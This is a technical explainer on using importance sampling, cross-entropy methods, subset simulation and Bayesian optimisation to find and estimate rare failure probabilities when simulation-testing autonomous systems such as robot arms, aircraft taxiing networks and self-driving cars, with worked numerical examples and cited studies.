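# Importance sampling and Bayesian optimisation for finding and measuring rare failures in safety testing

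## Why random testing misses rare failures

Safety validation means checking that a system meets its safety requirements in the conditions where people will use it. For self-driving cars, aircraft software and factory robots, much of this work happens in simulation. Engineers set up a situation, let the system run, record the outcome and repeat with another. A mature system passes nearly all of these tests, and engineers learn far less from a pass than from a failure, even though both take the same effort to run.

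Importance sampling and Bayesian optimisation are two statistical methods for making better use of test runs. Importance sampling draws tests from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result to correct for that choice, so that the weighted average estimates the failure rate in real use. Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to past runs and uses the model's predictions, and how uncertain they are, to choose the next run.

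### What goes into a run and what comes out

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the system under test as a black box, which means the tester chooses inputs and observes outputs without using the system's internal workings. They do this because formal verification often cannot handle large systems, such as neural networks with millions of weights. Formal verification can prove from a mathematical model that no failure exists, but it has to consider every possible execution.

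The input to a run is a configuration, written x, which is one setting of the environment variables. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that sorts objects from a conveyor belt into buckets. The arm learned to do this from human demonstrations, and an operator works beside it and corrects it with gestures. The danger is that the arm and the operator come too close. The variables that affect this danger include the light in the work area and the operator's speed, which ranges from 0 to 2 m/s. If every variable except the operator's speed is fixed, a configuration is a single number, and x = 1.3 means the operator moves at 1.3 m/s.

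The output is a margin, m(x), which measures how far the run stayed from failure. For the arm, it is the smallest distance between human and robot during the run, and a run fails if that distance is at or below the failure threshold of 0.10 m. This threshold is a round figure for illustration. Camilli and colleagues do not specify one because the arm's safety zone changes size with its motion. A margin gives more information than a pass or fail result. Runs with margins of 0.12 m and 0.90 m both pass, but only the 0.12 m run is a reason to test nearby speeds more closely. Some systems give only a pass or fail result. For example, the runway detector tested in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) either finds the runway or misses it.

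The failure region is the set of configurations in which the system fails. It can have several separate parts, called failure modes. For example, the arm might fail with fast-moving people because it cannot stop in time, and also with people who stand almost still because the camera software classifies them as background.

The operating distribution p(x) describes how often each configuration occurs in real use. Engineers can build it from data or expert knowledge, but not from the range of 0 to 2 m/s alone, which shows which speeds are possible but not how common they are. Suppose the arm fails at every speed above 1.8 m/s. A tester who spreads runs evenly over the range will see 10% of them fail. If operators exceed 1.8 m/s in one movement out of a thousand, the failure probability, meaning the share of the operating distribution that lies in the failure region, is 0.1%. The arm fails at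 the same speeds in both cases, but the tester chooses those speeds more often than operators use them.

### Three tasks

Another example is purely mathematical, so it is easy to check. A single variable x follows a standard normal distribution in use (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the system fails when x exceeds 3. The margin is 3 − x and the threshold is 0. The failure probability is 0.00135, or about one use in 741.

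Corso and colleagues distinguish three things a tester may want from such a system. Falsification is the search for any x in the failure region. Here x = 5 would count, even though the variable exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the x in the failure region with the highest p(x), which here is x = 3, at the boundary. Failure probability estimation is the estimation of the probability of failure, here 0.00135, which is the average over p(x) of an indicator that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise.

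Falsification suits engineers who want to find and repair faults, but regulators and customers who must decide whether to accept the system need the probability of failure, which a successful search does not supply. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods because they tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the failure region unexplored. A tester could not work out the failure probability of 0.00135 from a thousand failing configurations near x = 5. Moss and colleagues point out that a method which estimates the probability has to model the whole distribution of failures, and that the tester can also use this model to find a failing configuration and the most likely failure.

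### The cost of random testing

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw N configurations from p(x), run them all, and divide the number of failures by N. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, is right on average and doesn't require knowing where the failure region lies, but it needs many runs when failures are rare.

In the normal example, 1,000 runs produce 1.35 failures on average. The chance of seeing none is 0.99865 to the power 1,000, or 26%. The chance of seeing exactly one is 35%, two is 24%, and three or more is 15%. The tester will therefore report a failure rate of 0, 0.001, 0.002 or higher, depending mostly on luck.

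The general formula follows from the fact that each run is a coin toss with failure probability P. The number of failures in N runs has variance N × P × (1 − P), so the estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of √(P(1 − P)/N). What matters for a small P is the error relative to P itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − P) / (N × P))

With P = 0.00135 and N = 1,000, the relative standard error is 86%. To reduce it to 10%, the tester needs N = (1 − P)/(P × 0.1²), or about 74,000 runs. Each tenfold drop in P multiplies that number by about ten. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, calls this the "curse of rarity".

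How serious this problem is depends on how long each run takes. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* that a single driving simulation takes a minute or more in some scenarios. At one minute each, 74,000 runs take 51 days. Running five simulators in parallel gave them roughly a three- to fivefold speed-up, which would cut the 51 days to between 10 and 17. But a system ten times safer would need about ten times as many runs, which would more than cancel the speed-up.

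Random testing does work when failures are common. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network and a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centreline of the runway. In over 4,000 random runs the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway altogether. Nobody needs a clever sampler to find failures like these. Then the team retrained the network, and the best new version left the runway in 0.6% of runs. The improvement made the remaining failures about seventeen times as expensive to measure:

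| Event | Share of runs | Runs for a 10% relative standard error | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet misses its requirement | 44.8% | about 120 | 2 hours |
| TaxiNet leaves the runway | 9.1% | about 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Retrained TaxiNet leaves the runway | 0.6% | about 16,600 | 12 days |
| Normal example, x above 3 | 0.135% | about 74,000 | 51 days |
| A one-in-a-million failure | 0.0001% | about 100 million | 190 years |

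A tester might only want to show that P is below some limit, rather than estimate it, but even this takes many runs. A thousand runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 0.003, which is more than twice the true value in the normal example. To claim that P is below 0.00135, the tester needs about 2,200 runs without a failure. Corso and colleagues give a cruder calculation based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can differ from its expected value. It would require about a million such runs for the same claim because it ignores the low variance of rare events.

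Faster computers have not solved the problem. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, still name the large number of long, compute-intensive simulations as a main obstacle to confident results. Their baseline is 1,000 simulated drives per scenario. For one of their rules, which forbids the car from lingering at low speed, the rarest violation occurred in 2% of drives. A thousand drives measure a 2% event with a relative standard error of 22%, which is tolerable for comparing methods. For a failure as rare as the one in the normal example, the same number of drives would again give an error of 86%.

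DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another. At most combinations of distance and speed, sudden braking by the lead car is harmless, and it causes a crash only near the edge of safe operation. Tests drawn from ordinary driving fall almost entirely among the safe combinations, so most are wasted. After a few dozen runs, the tester usually has some idea of where the edge is, because safety margins shrink as tests get closer to it. Plain random testing doesn't use this information, because it draws every run from the same distribution regardless of earlier results.

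### Active and passive samplers

VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, supports both ways of testing. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop in which a sampler picks a configuration, a simulator runs it, and a monitor scores the resulting behaviour against the safety requirement. Some samplers use that score to choose the next configuration, and others ignore it.

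Passive samplers, which ignore feedback, include uniform random sampling and Halton sequences, which are deterministic lists of points that fill a range more evenly than random draws do. Active samplers use feedback, and the 2019 paper names two: Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy sampling, an adaptive relative of importance sampling. The paper also classes simulated annealing as passive, whereas *Search Techniques*, a page of VerifAI's documentation, lists it as active. The documentation fits the usual algorithm better, because simulated annealing uses feedback as it moves through the configurations, comparing each new score with the old one to decide whether to accept the step.

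Active sampling finds more failures per run, but the tester can no longer estimate the failure probability simply by counting them. Viswanadha and colleagues ran several samplers on seven driving scenarios, with 30 minutes for each, and counted a failure whenever another vehicle came within 5 metres of the test car, measured centre to centre. Cross-entropy sampling found more failures than the Halton sequence. But they computed confidence intervals for the probability of unsafe behaviour only for the Halton runs, because the intervals assume uniform random sampling and active sampling violates that assumption.

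Dreossi and colleagues report a failure rate that is hard to interpret because they describe their sampling in two ways. A neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. In the figure caption, the 1,000 settings are randomly sampled, but in the main text, the network's reward function guides the sampler. If the settings were random, 3.8% estimates the share of the tested ranges in which the controller fails. If feedback guided them, 3.8% reflects both how prone the controller is to failure and how well the sampler found failures.

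### Two meanings of "updating the prior"

Dreossi and colleagues explain both active samplers in a single sentence, which uses the word "prior" for distributions over two different things. Cross-entropy sampling "updates the prior distribution by minimizing cross-entropy", and Bayesian optimisation "updates the prior from the posterior over a user-provided objective function".

In cross-entropy sampling, and in importance sampling generally, the prior is a distribution over configurations that determines where the next tests will fall. For the robot arm, it might start as a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 m/s. If the runs with the smallest distances cluster between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, the method shifts the distribution so that most of the next batch comes from that range. According to the documentation of Scenic, the language VerifAI's users use to describe test scenes, the sampled values converge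 to a distribution concentrated where the score is lowest. Fremont and colleagues use "prior" in this sense when they suggest that an engineer with a hunch about where failures lie could build it into the starting distribution.

In Bayesian optimisation, the prior is a belief about how the system responds. Before any run, the tester might expect a margin of 0.50 m at every speed, give or take 0.20 m. A run at 1.5 m/s then gives a margin of 0.15 m. The prediction for 1.5 m/s moves to 0.15 m, the predictions for 1.4 and 1.6 m/s fall most of the way to 0.15 m and become more certain, and the prediction for 0.2 m/s hardly changes. Moss and colleagues represent this belief with a Gaussian process, which they define as a distribution over the functions that could have produced the observations. A separate rule, the infill criterion, uses this distribution to choose where to test next.

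People sometimes confuse Bayesian optimisation with importance sampling. Camilli and colleagues, who propose feeding test results back into a risk model, cite the VerifAI paper and describe Bayesian optimisation as an importance sampling technique that updates "a prior sampling distribution". *D4+* (2025), a study of adversarial driving manoeuvres that tries both VerifAI samplers, distinguishes the two methods. It describes Bayesian optimisation as starting from a prior belief about the function, and uses the phrase "based on importance sampling" only for cross-entropy.

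Neither of these priors is the operating distribution p(x), and no test result should change p(x). A hundred simulated collisions at 1.9 m/s are evidence about the arm, but not that operators move at that speed. A tester who has run most of the tests at that end of the range therefore has to account for p(x) when using the collisions to estimate a failure probability.

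## Importance sampling: testing from one distribution and correcting to another

The robot arm failed in 10% of the evenly spread tests. It fails at speeds above 1.8 m/s, which operators reach in only 0.1% of their movements. The tests therefore include these speeds 100 times too often, and the tester can correct for this by counting each failure as one hundredth of a failure (assuming that all speeds above 1.8 m/s are equally common in use). A thousand tests produce about 100 failures, which count as 1 failure in 1,000 tests, matching the true failure probability of 0.1%.

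Importance sampling is the general form of this correction. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces its use for small probabilities to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

### The estimator

The tester chooses a proposal distribution, q(x), draws N configurations from it and runs the system in each one. A passing run scores 0. A failing run scores its importance weight, which is how common the configuration is in use divided by how common it is in testing:

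w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimate of the failure probability P is the sum of the scores divided by N.

In the normal example, where the system fails when x exceeds 3, suppose q has the same shape as p but is centred at 3 instead of 0. Dividing p by q gives w(x) = exp(4.5 − 3x). If four runs draw x = 1.8, 2.4, 3.2 and 3.9, the first two pass and score 0. The third scores 0.0061 and the fourth 0.0007, because x = 3.9 is much rarer in use. The average of the four scores is 0.0017, close to the true 0.00135, though an estimate from four runs can easily be further off.

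To see why this works for any suitable q, write I(x) for the failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). The expected score of one run is the average of I(x) × w(x) over q:

∫ I(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) × p(x) dx = P

The q in the weight cancels the q that generated the run, so the estimate is unbiased. If the whole set of N runs were repeated many times, the estimates would average to P.

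The cancellation requires q(x) to be positive wherever the system fails and p(x) is positive. Suppose the arm also fails with people who stand almost still, and the tester never draws a speed below 0.3 m/s. Those failures never enter the sum, so as the tester adds runs, the estimate converges to the probability of the other failures alone. The distribution q can leave out configurations in which the system passes, since they would score 0 anyway. The tester also has to know p(x) well enough to calculate it at every failing configuration.

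### The best possible proposal

An unbiased estimate can still be far from P in any one set of runs. How far depends on the variance of a single score, which the tester divides by N to get the variance of the estimate:

variance of one score = ∫ I(x) × p(x)² / q(x) dx − P²

This variance is zero if every run returns the same score. That score would have to be P, since the scores average to P. Setting I(x) × p(x) / q(x) equal to P and solving for q gives the optimal proposal:

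q*(x) = I(x) × p(x) / P

This is the operating distribution restricted to the failure region and scaled up to add up to 1 again. Hesterberg credits the general result to Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*. With q*, every run would fail and a single run would give P exactly. But *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) points out that q* can't be used directly, because its formula has P, the quantity the tester wants to find, in the denominator. Using q* would also require knowing the whole failure region in advance.

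The formula is still a useful guide to choosing a proposal. A good one puts many runs in the failure region and samples the failures that are most common in use most often. The normal distribution centred at 3 does both, since half of its runs fail and most of those are not far above 3. The integral in the variance formula comes to 7.99 × 10⁻⁶, and subtracting P² leaves a variance of 6.17 × 10⁻⁶ for one run. The variance of one random test is P × (1 − P), or 1.35 × 10⁻³, which is about 218 times as large.

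| Proposal | Runs that fail | Relative standard error with 1,000 runs | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating distribution (random testing) | 0.135% | 86% | about 74,000 |
| Normal centred at 3 | 50% | 5.8% | about 340 |
| Normal centred at 5 | 97.7% | 15% | about 2,400 |

The last row shows that finding more failures doesn't always improve the estimate. Nearly every run from the proposal centred at 5 fails, but mostly near x = 5, a value that almost never occurs in use. A failure at x = 3 has 22,000 times the weight of one at x = 5, so the estimate depends on the few runs that land near the boundary.

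The gain is larger for rarer failures. Hesterberg used the same kind of shift to estimate a probability of 1% and reduced the variance 37-fold, compared with 218-fold here.

The width of q matters too. An engineer might fit a normal distribution to the failures, which in this example have a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The resulting estimate has infinite variance, even though the fitted curve looks close to q*. The curve falls off much faster than p(x), so the weights grow without limit as x increases. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also give infinite variance.

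An estimate with infinite variance can still be accurate. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, for a failure region like this one, the estimate from the fitted normal gets close to P with a modest number of runs, however rare the failure. The configurations with enormous weights are so rare, even among failures, that missing them hardly changes the estimate. They also conjecture that the error of random testing may shrink faster than that of the fitted proposal once there are enough runs for random testing to work.

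### A second failure mode

Now suppose the system also fails when x is below −3. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the true failure probability doubles to 0.0027. The tester doesn't know about the second mode and draws 1,000 runs from the same proposal, centred at 3.

This proposal meets the condition for an unbiased estimate, because a normal density is positive everywhere. But only about one draw in a billion falls below −3, so the chance that any of the 1,000 runs hits the second mode is roughly one in a million. The tester almost certainly sees about 500 failures, all above 3, and reports a failure probability of about 0.00135 with a relative standard error of 5.8%. That estimate is half the true probability, but the results look the same as they did when there was only one mode.

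The estimate is still unbiased, but only because the one set of runs in a million that hits the second mode gives an overestimate large enough to balance all the low estimates. A failure at x = −3 has a weight of about 729,000, and one further out has an even larger weight. Dividing by 1,000 runs gives an estimated probability of more than 700. The true relative standard error is about 75,000%. The tester reports only 5.8% because they have to estimate the variance from the same runs that missed the mode.

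Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this weakness is general. If testers stop once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, they will very probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even if q is a terrible match for the problem. A small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate result.

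They also give a rule for how many runs the tester needs, which is roughly e^D. Here D is the average logarithm of q*(x)/q(x) over failures as they occur in use. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution matches another. The rule gives about 3.5 runs with one failure mode, so a handful is enough to get an estimate in the right range, but about 33,000 with two modes.

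But 33,000 runs from this proposal would have only about a one-in-30,000 chance of hitting the second mode. The rule works when the logarithms cluster around their average, as Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem assumes, and here they don't. The ratio is typically about 2 for failures above 3 and about 630 million for failures below −3. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that covers such cases. The ratio must be small compared with the number of runs for nearly all failures, so the tester needs far more than 630 million runs. They also prove that the number of observed failures can grow without limit while the estimate stays inaccurate, so the 500 failures above 3 don't show that the estimate is accurate.

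Methods that learn q from earlier runs can fail in the same way. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) compares several of them on a problem with three failure regions, averaging results over 50 repetitions. A proposal with light tails, which rarely produces configurations far from its centre, missed the third region and gave a clearly biased estimate. A proposal with heavier tails had a better chance of finding that region.

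### Defensive mixtures

The usual remedy is to draw some of the runs from the operating distribution. Hesterberg calls this a defensive mixture:

q(x) = λ × p(x) + (1 − λ) × q₀(x)

Here q₀ is the tester's original proposal and λ is the share of runs drawn from p. Hesterberg usually sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Since q(x) is never smaller than λ × p(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. He writes that the mixture "prevents accidental underrepresentation of some region of the sample space".

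To check this claim on the two-mode example, let λ be 0.1, so that 100 of the 1,000 runs come from p and 900 from the normal centred at 3. The weight of a failure at x = −3 drops from 729,000 to 10. If there were only one failure mode, mixing in p would raise the relative standard error only slightly, from 5.8% to 6.1%.

With two modes, the 100 random runs produce only 0.135 failures below −3 on average. In 87% of cases they produce none, and the tester again reports about 0.00135 with a small error. In most of the remaining cases they produce exactly one, which adds 10/1,000, or 0.01, to the estimate, bringing it to about 0.011, four times the true value. The true relative standard error is 136%, while 1,000 purely random tests would have given 61%. The tester needs about 2,200 draws from p, and therefore 22,000 runs in total, to have a 95% chance of hitting the second mode.

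The mixture limits the variance to at most 1/λ times that of random testing (Hesterberg's bound), and 136% is much better than 75,000%. But the bound is relative to random testing, which is poor at finding rare failures. If q₀ misses a mode, the tester has only the random share of the runs to find it.

Hesterberg's own case study shows how much it helps to know where the modes are. He estimated a probability of about 0.003 that an electricity company would run out of oil during a three-month winter. A mixture of the operating distribution and one shifted distribution was 12 times as efficient as random sampling. He then used a separate shifted distribution for each of the seven combinations of months that could cause a shortage, such as January alone or December and January together. This mixture was 55 times as efficient. He could list the combinations because he knew how the oil stock ran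 down, but testers of neural networks usually have no such list.

### Self-normalised weights and effective sample size

Sometimes a tester knows how common one configuration is relative to another but not the constant that makes p(x) add up to 1. The self-normalised estimate divides the summed weights of the failing runs by the summed weights of all runs. The unknown constant appears in both sums and cancels.

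The self-normalised estimate is biased, although Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that the bias usually becomes negligible as N grows. It also depends on the weights of passing runs, so q has to cover all of p(x), which a proposal that concentrates on failures does badly. Hesterberg compared the methods on his 1% example, with 40 runs per estimate and 2,000 repetitions. The mean squared error, in squared percentage points, was 0.068 for the ordinary importance sampling estimate, 2.475 for random sampling without importance sampling, and 4.14 for the self-normalised estimate. He recommends the ordinary estimate for small probabilities.

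Testers often judge a set of weights by its effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

People read the result as the number of draws from p(x) that would be as informative as the N weighted runs. It equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula is derived through a series of approximations that remove the quantity being estimated. It therefore gives the same answer whether the tester wants the average of x or the probability of a rare failure.

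The effective sample size can be higher for a bad proposal than for a good one. In random testing every weight is 1, so 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of 1,000, but the relative standard error in the normal example is 86%. For the proposal centred at 3, the large-sample version of the formula gives an effective sample size of 0.12, but the relative standard error is only 5.8%.

Elvira and colleagues suggest a version that uses only the weights of failing runs when estimating a failure probability. It gives about 228 for the proposal centred at 3, which fits that proposal's accuracy much better. But it also gives about 228 when the tester has missed the second failure mode, because failures that never occurred in testing have no weights to include.

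Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, and suggest 1% as a possible limit. In the two-mode example, the largest share among the failing runs is about 0.8%, so this check passes too. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's own counterexample, q chooses evenly among a million points, while p puts half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until a run lands on that one point, every observed weight is the same and nothing looks wrong.

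Hesterberg recommends a simpler check, which is to confirm that the average weight over all runs is close to 1. This would help in that counterexample, where the average is 0.5. No equivalent check exists for a missed failure mode, because the weights of the failing runs, summed and divided by N, should equal P, and the tester doesn't know P.

### Many variables

The examples so far have a single variable. With several independent variables, a configuration's weight is the product of one factor per variable, so small errors in the proposal multiply.

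Suppose the system again fails only when the first variable exceeds 3, but each configuration also includes other standard normal variables that don't affect failure. The tester, who doesn't know this, correctly centres the first variable at 3 but also unnecessarily shifts each of the others by half a standard deviation. Each extra shift multiplies the weight by a factor whose average is 1 and whose average square is e^0.25, or 1.28. These average squares multiply together, so ten extra shifts raise the average squared score about 12-fold and forty raise it about 22,000-fold.

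| Irrelevant variables shifted | Relative standard error with 1,000 runs | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | about 340 |
| 10 | 23% | about 5,200 |
| 20 | 81% | about 65,000 |
| 40 | 980% | about 9.7 million |

Half the runs fail in every row, so the tester sees as many failures as before. Random testing needs about 74,000 runs however many irrelevant variables there are. With 20 unnecessary shifts, importance sampling has lost almost all its advantage, and with 40 it needs 130 times as many runs as random testing.

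Statisticians know the extreme form of this problem from particle filters, which track a changing system, such as the weather, by weighting many simulated states according to how well they match observations. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains that the spread of the log weights typically grows in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. In the example above, shifting 400 variables by half a standard deviation gives a spread of 10. With 1,000 runs, the largest weight is then typically around 15 times the second largest, so one run largely determines the result. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) proves that the largest weight's share of the total approaches 1 as the dimension grows, unless the number of samples grows extremely fast. Effective sample size does detect this problem, because it falls towards 1 when one weight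 dominates.

Extra variables do no harm if the tester leaves them at their operating distribution, because their factors in the weight are then exactly 1. It is hard to know which variables to shift, and by how much relative to each other. Beh and colleagues study a failure region with a flat boundary in many dimensions, where the best proposal shifts the configurations straight towards that boundary. They find that the direction of the shift is especially important, because the mismatch between q and q* grows without limit unless that direction gets closer and closer to the true one as failures become rarer.

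## Learning the sampling distribution from earlier runs

In the normal example, a tester who knows that the system fails above 3 can centre the proposal there by hand. With a real system, the tester has to use earlier runs to find out where to centre it. Adaptive importance sampling does this in rounds, using the results of each to choose the next proposal.

The first round usually contains too few failures to learn from, so adaptive methods start with near misses, which are much more common, and work towards the failures.

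### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein introduced the cross-entropy method for estimating the probabilities of rare events. One common version keeps the worst tenth of the runs in each round:

1. Draw a batch of configurations from the current q(x), starting with q = p, and run them.
2. Sort the runs by margin and set an intermediate threshold that only the worst tenth reach. If that threshold is already beyond the failure threshold, use the failure threshold instead.
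3. Give each run that reaches the threshold its importance weight and refit q to the weighted runs.
4. Repeat until the intermediate threshold reaches the failure threshold. Then draw a fresh batch from the final q and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

The refitting step picks, from a chosen family of distributions, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. The target is p(x) restricted to configurations beyond the intermediate threshold. For normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation of 1, this only requires setting the new centre to the weighted average of the runs kept.

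In the normal example, the worst tenth of the first round are the runs with x above 1.28. Their average is 1.755, which becomes the new centre. In the second round, the worst tenth lie above 3.04. This is past the failure threshold, so the tester keeps every run above 3. Their weighted average is 3.283. (These are the values for very large batches; small batches scatter around them.)

| Round | Centre of q | Runs kept | Runs that fail | New centre |
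|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x above 1.28 | 0.135% | 1.755 |
| 2 | 1.755 | x above 3 | 10.7% | 3.283 |
| Estimate | 3.283 | – | 61% | – |

The final proposal is about as accurate as the one centred at 3 by hand, so reaching a 10% error again takes about 340 runs. The two learning rounds add 1,000 runs each, for a total of 2,340, compared with 74,000 for random testing.

The weights in step 3 keep the proposal near the failures that are most common in use. In the second round, a failure at x = 3 has nearly six times the weight of one at x = 4. Without weights, the proposal's centre would move to 3.48, then 4.00, then 4.29, and continue outwards. That might help with falsification, but it would make the probability estimate worse.

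The tester also has to choose which parameters to refit. Refitting the standard deviation too would shrink it to 0.27 and give the estimate infinite variance, as with the fitted normal in the previous section.

### A highway experiment

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a simulated self-driving car sharing about 2 km of the I-80 highway in California with five other vehicles. Each configuration had roughly 500 variables, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. Of these variables, 404 were weights of a neural network that the team had trained to imitate recorded human drivers and used to drive the other vehicles. The margin was the shortest time to collision during the run.

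The importance weights could easily become unstable with so many variables, so the team let the proposal shift the average of each network weight by at most 0.01. This limit also kept the driving reasonably realistic. Under the learned proposal, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

For a driving policy that relied on lidar, they estimated the probability that the time to collision would fall to 0.14 seconds or less:

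| Method | Runs for the estimate | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,300,000 | 12.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Random testing | 100,000 | 20 × 10⁻⁶ | 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The cross-entropy estimate is more precise than random testing with the same number of runs, but the table doesn't count the runs used to learn the proposal. At the reported settings, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If the team had spent all 600,000 runs, including those used for learning, on random testing, the standard error would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁶, smaller than that of the cross-entropy estimate. Across other thresholds and settings, the team reports variance reductions of 2 to 16 times, so learning the proposal saved more runs than it used in only some cases.

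The method made better use of computing time on a second policy, which drove from camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. The team reused the settings they had tuned on the lidar policy and needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. The learned proposal then produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random testing.

O'Kelly and colleagues report results at four thresholds for each of two policies, and the cross-entropy estimate is below the best random estimate in seven of the eight cases. The camera policy's widest gap is 19.0 × 10⁻⁵ against 43.2 × 10⁻⁵, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. This pattern is worrying because missing a failure mode would lower the cross-entropy estimates. However, the seven cases are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because a run that falls below one threshold also falls below all the higher ones. The camera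 policy's random baseline also had only 50,000 runs, too few to settle the question.

### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Subset simulation also approaches failure through intermediate thresholds, but it doesn't fit a proposal. It writes the failure probability as a product. In the normal example, one configuration in ten exceeds 1.28, one in ten of those exceeds 2.33, and 13.5% of those exceed 3:

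0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs. The tester estimates the first by ordinary random testing. Estimating the second requires configurations drawn from p(x) whose runs exceed 1.28, which the tester gets by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Starting from a run that exceeds 1.28, the tester makes a small random change to x and runs the system again. If the new run also exceeds 1.28, the tester accepts it with probability p(new)/p(old), or always if the new configuration is more common in use. If the new run falls short or is not accepted, the tester counts the old run again. After many such steps, the configurations follow p(x) restricted to those whose runs exceed 1.28.

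With 1,000 independent runs per factor, the relative standard error would be 16%, compared with about 50% for 3,000 random tests. For a one-in-a-million failure, six factors of 0.1 would give an error of 23% with 6,000 runs, and random testing would need about 18 million runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because each run in a chain resembles the one before it.

Multilevel splitting uses the same product. It discards runs that fall short of a threshold, copies those that pass, and varies the copies to explore further.

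*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. A failing configuration keeps its full density p(x), while a passing one has its density multiplied by exp(−β × distance from the failure threshold). At β = 0 the result is the operating distribution, and as β grows it approaches the distribution of failures. The method raises β in steps, estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring distributions, and multiplies the ratios together.

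Because the penalty is gradual, the method can use the gradient of the margin, which shows how to change each variable to bring the system closer to failure. A neural network also reshapes the space so that neighbouring distributions overlap more, which makes the estimated ratios more accurate.

Sinha and colleagues compared the method with random testing and multilevel splitting, giving each the same number of simulator queries, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. These are the typical relative errors over ten trials:

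| System | Failure probability | Random testing | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, agent 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, agent 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

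Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's neural network controller, but only for starts at rest. With a small random starting speed, the car failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures formed a thin, sharply curved region that is hard to explore in small random steps, and splitting did worse than random testing.

The two racing agents had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first was more than twice as likely to score very badly. Random testing with the same budget couldn't distinguish between them at the lowest scores.

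The comparison somewhat favours neural bridge sampling, because a query counts the same whether or not it returns a gradient. The racing game supplied no gradients, so the team estimated them from a statistical model of the score. In a simple test problem, random testing was more efficient when the failure probability was above about one in a thousand, because the adaptive methods have overhead.

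### Sampling failures with a differentiable simulator

Some engineers want a varied set of likely failures to repair, and don't need their total probability. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, draw configurations from a distribution proportional to

p(x) × exp(cost)

where the cost is high when the system behaves badly. A configuration can score well by being common in use, by causing severe trouble, or by some of both.

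This is not quite the failure distribution, because it has no threshold. If the cost in the normal example is x − 3, the formula gives a normal distribution centred at 1, and only 2.3% of its draws fail. Tripling the cost moves the centre to 3, and half the draws fail. The scale of the cost function therefore determines how strongly the search favours failures over ordinary conditions. The sampler also doesn't supply the constant that makes the formula add up to 1, so it doesn't give a failure probability by itself.

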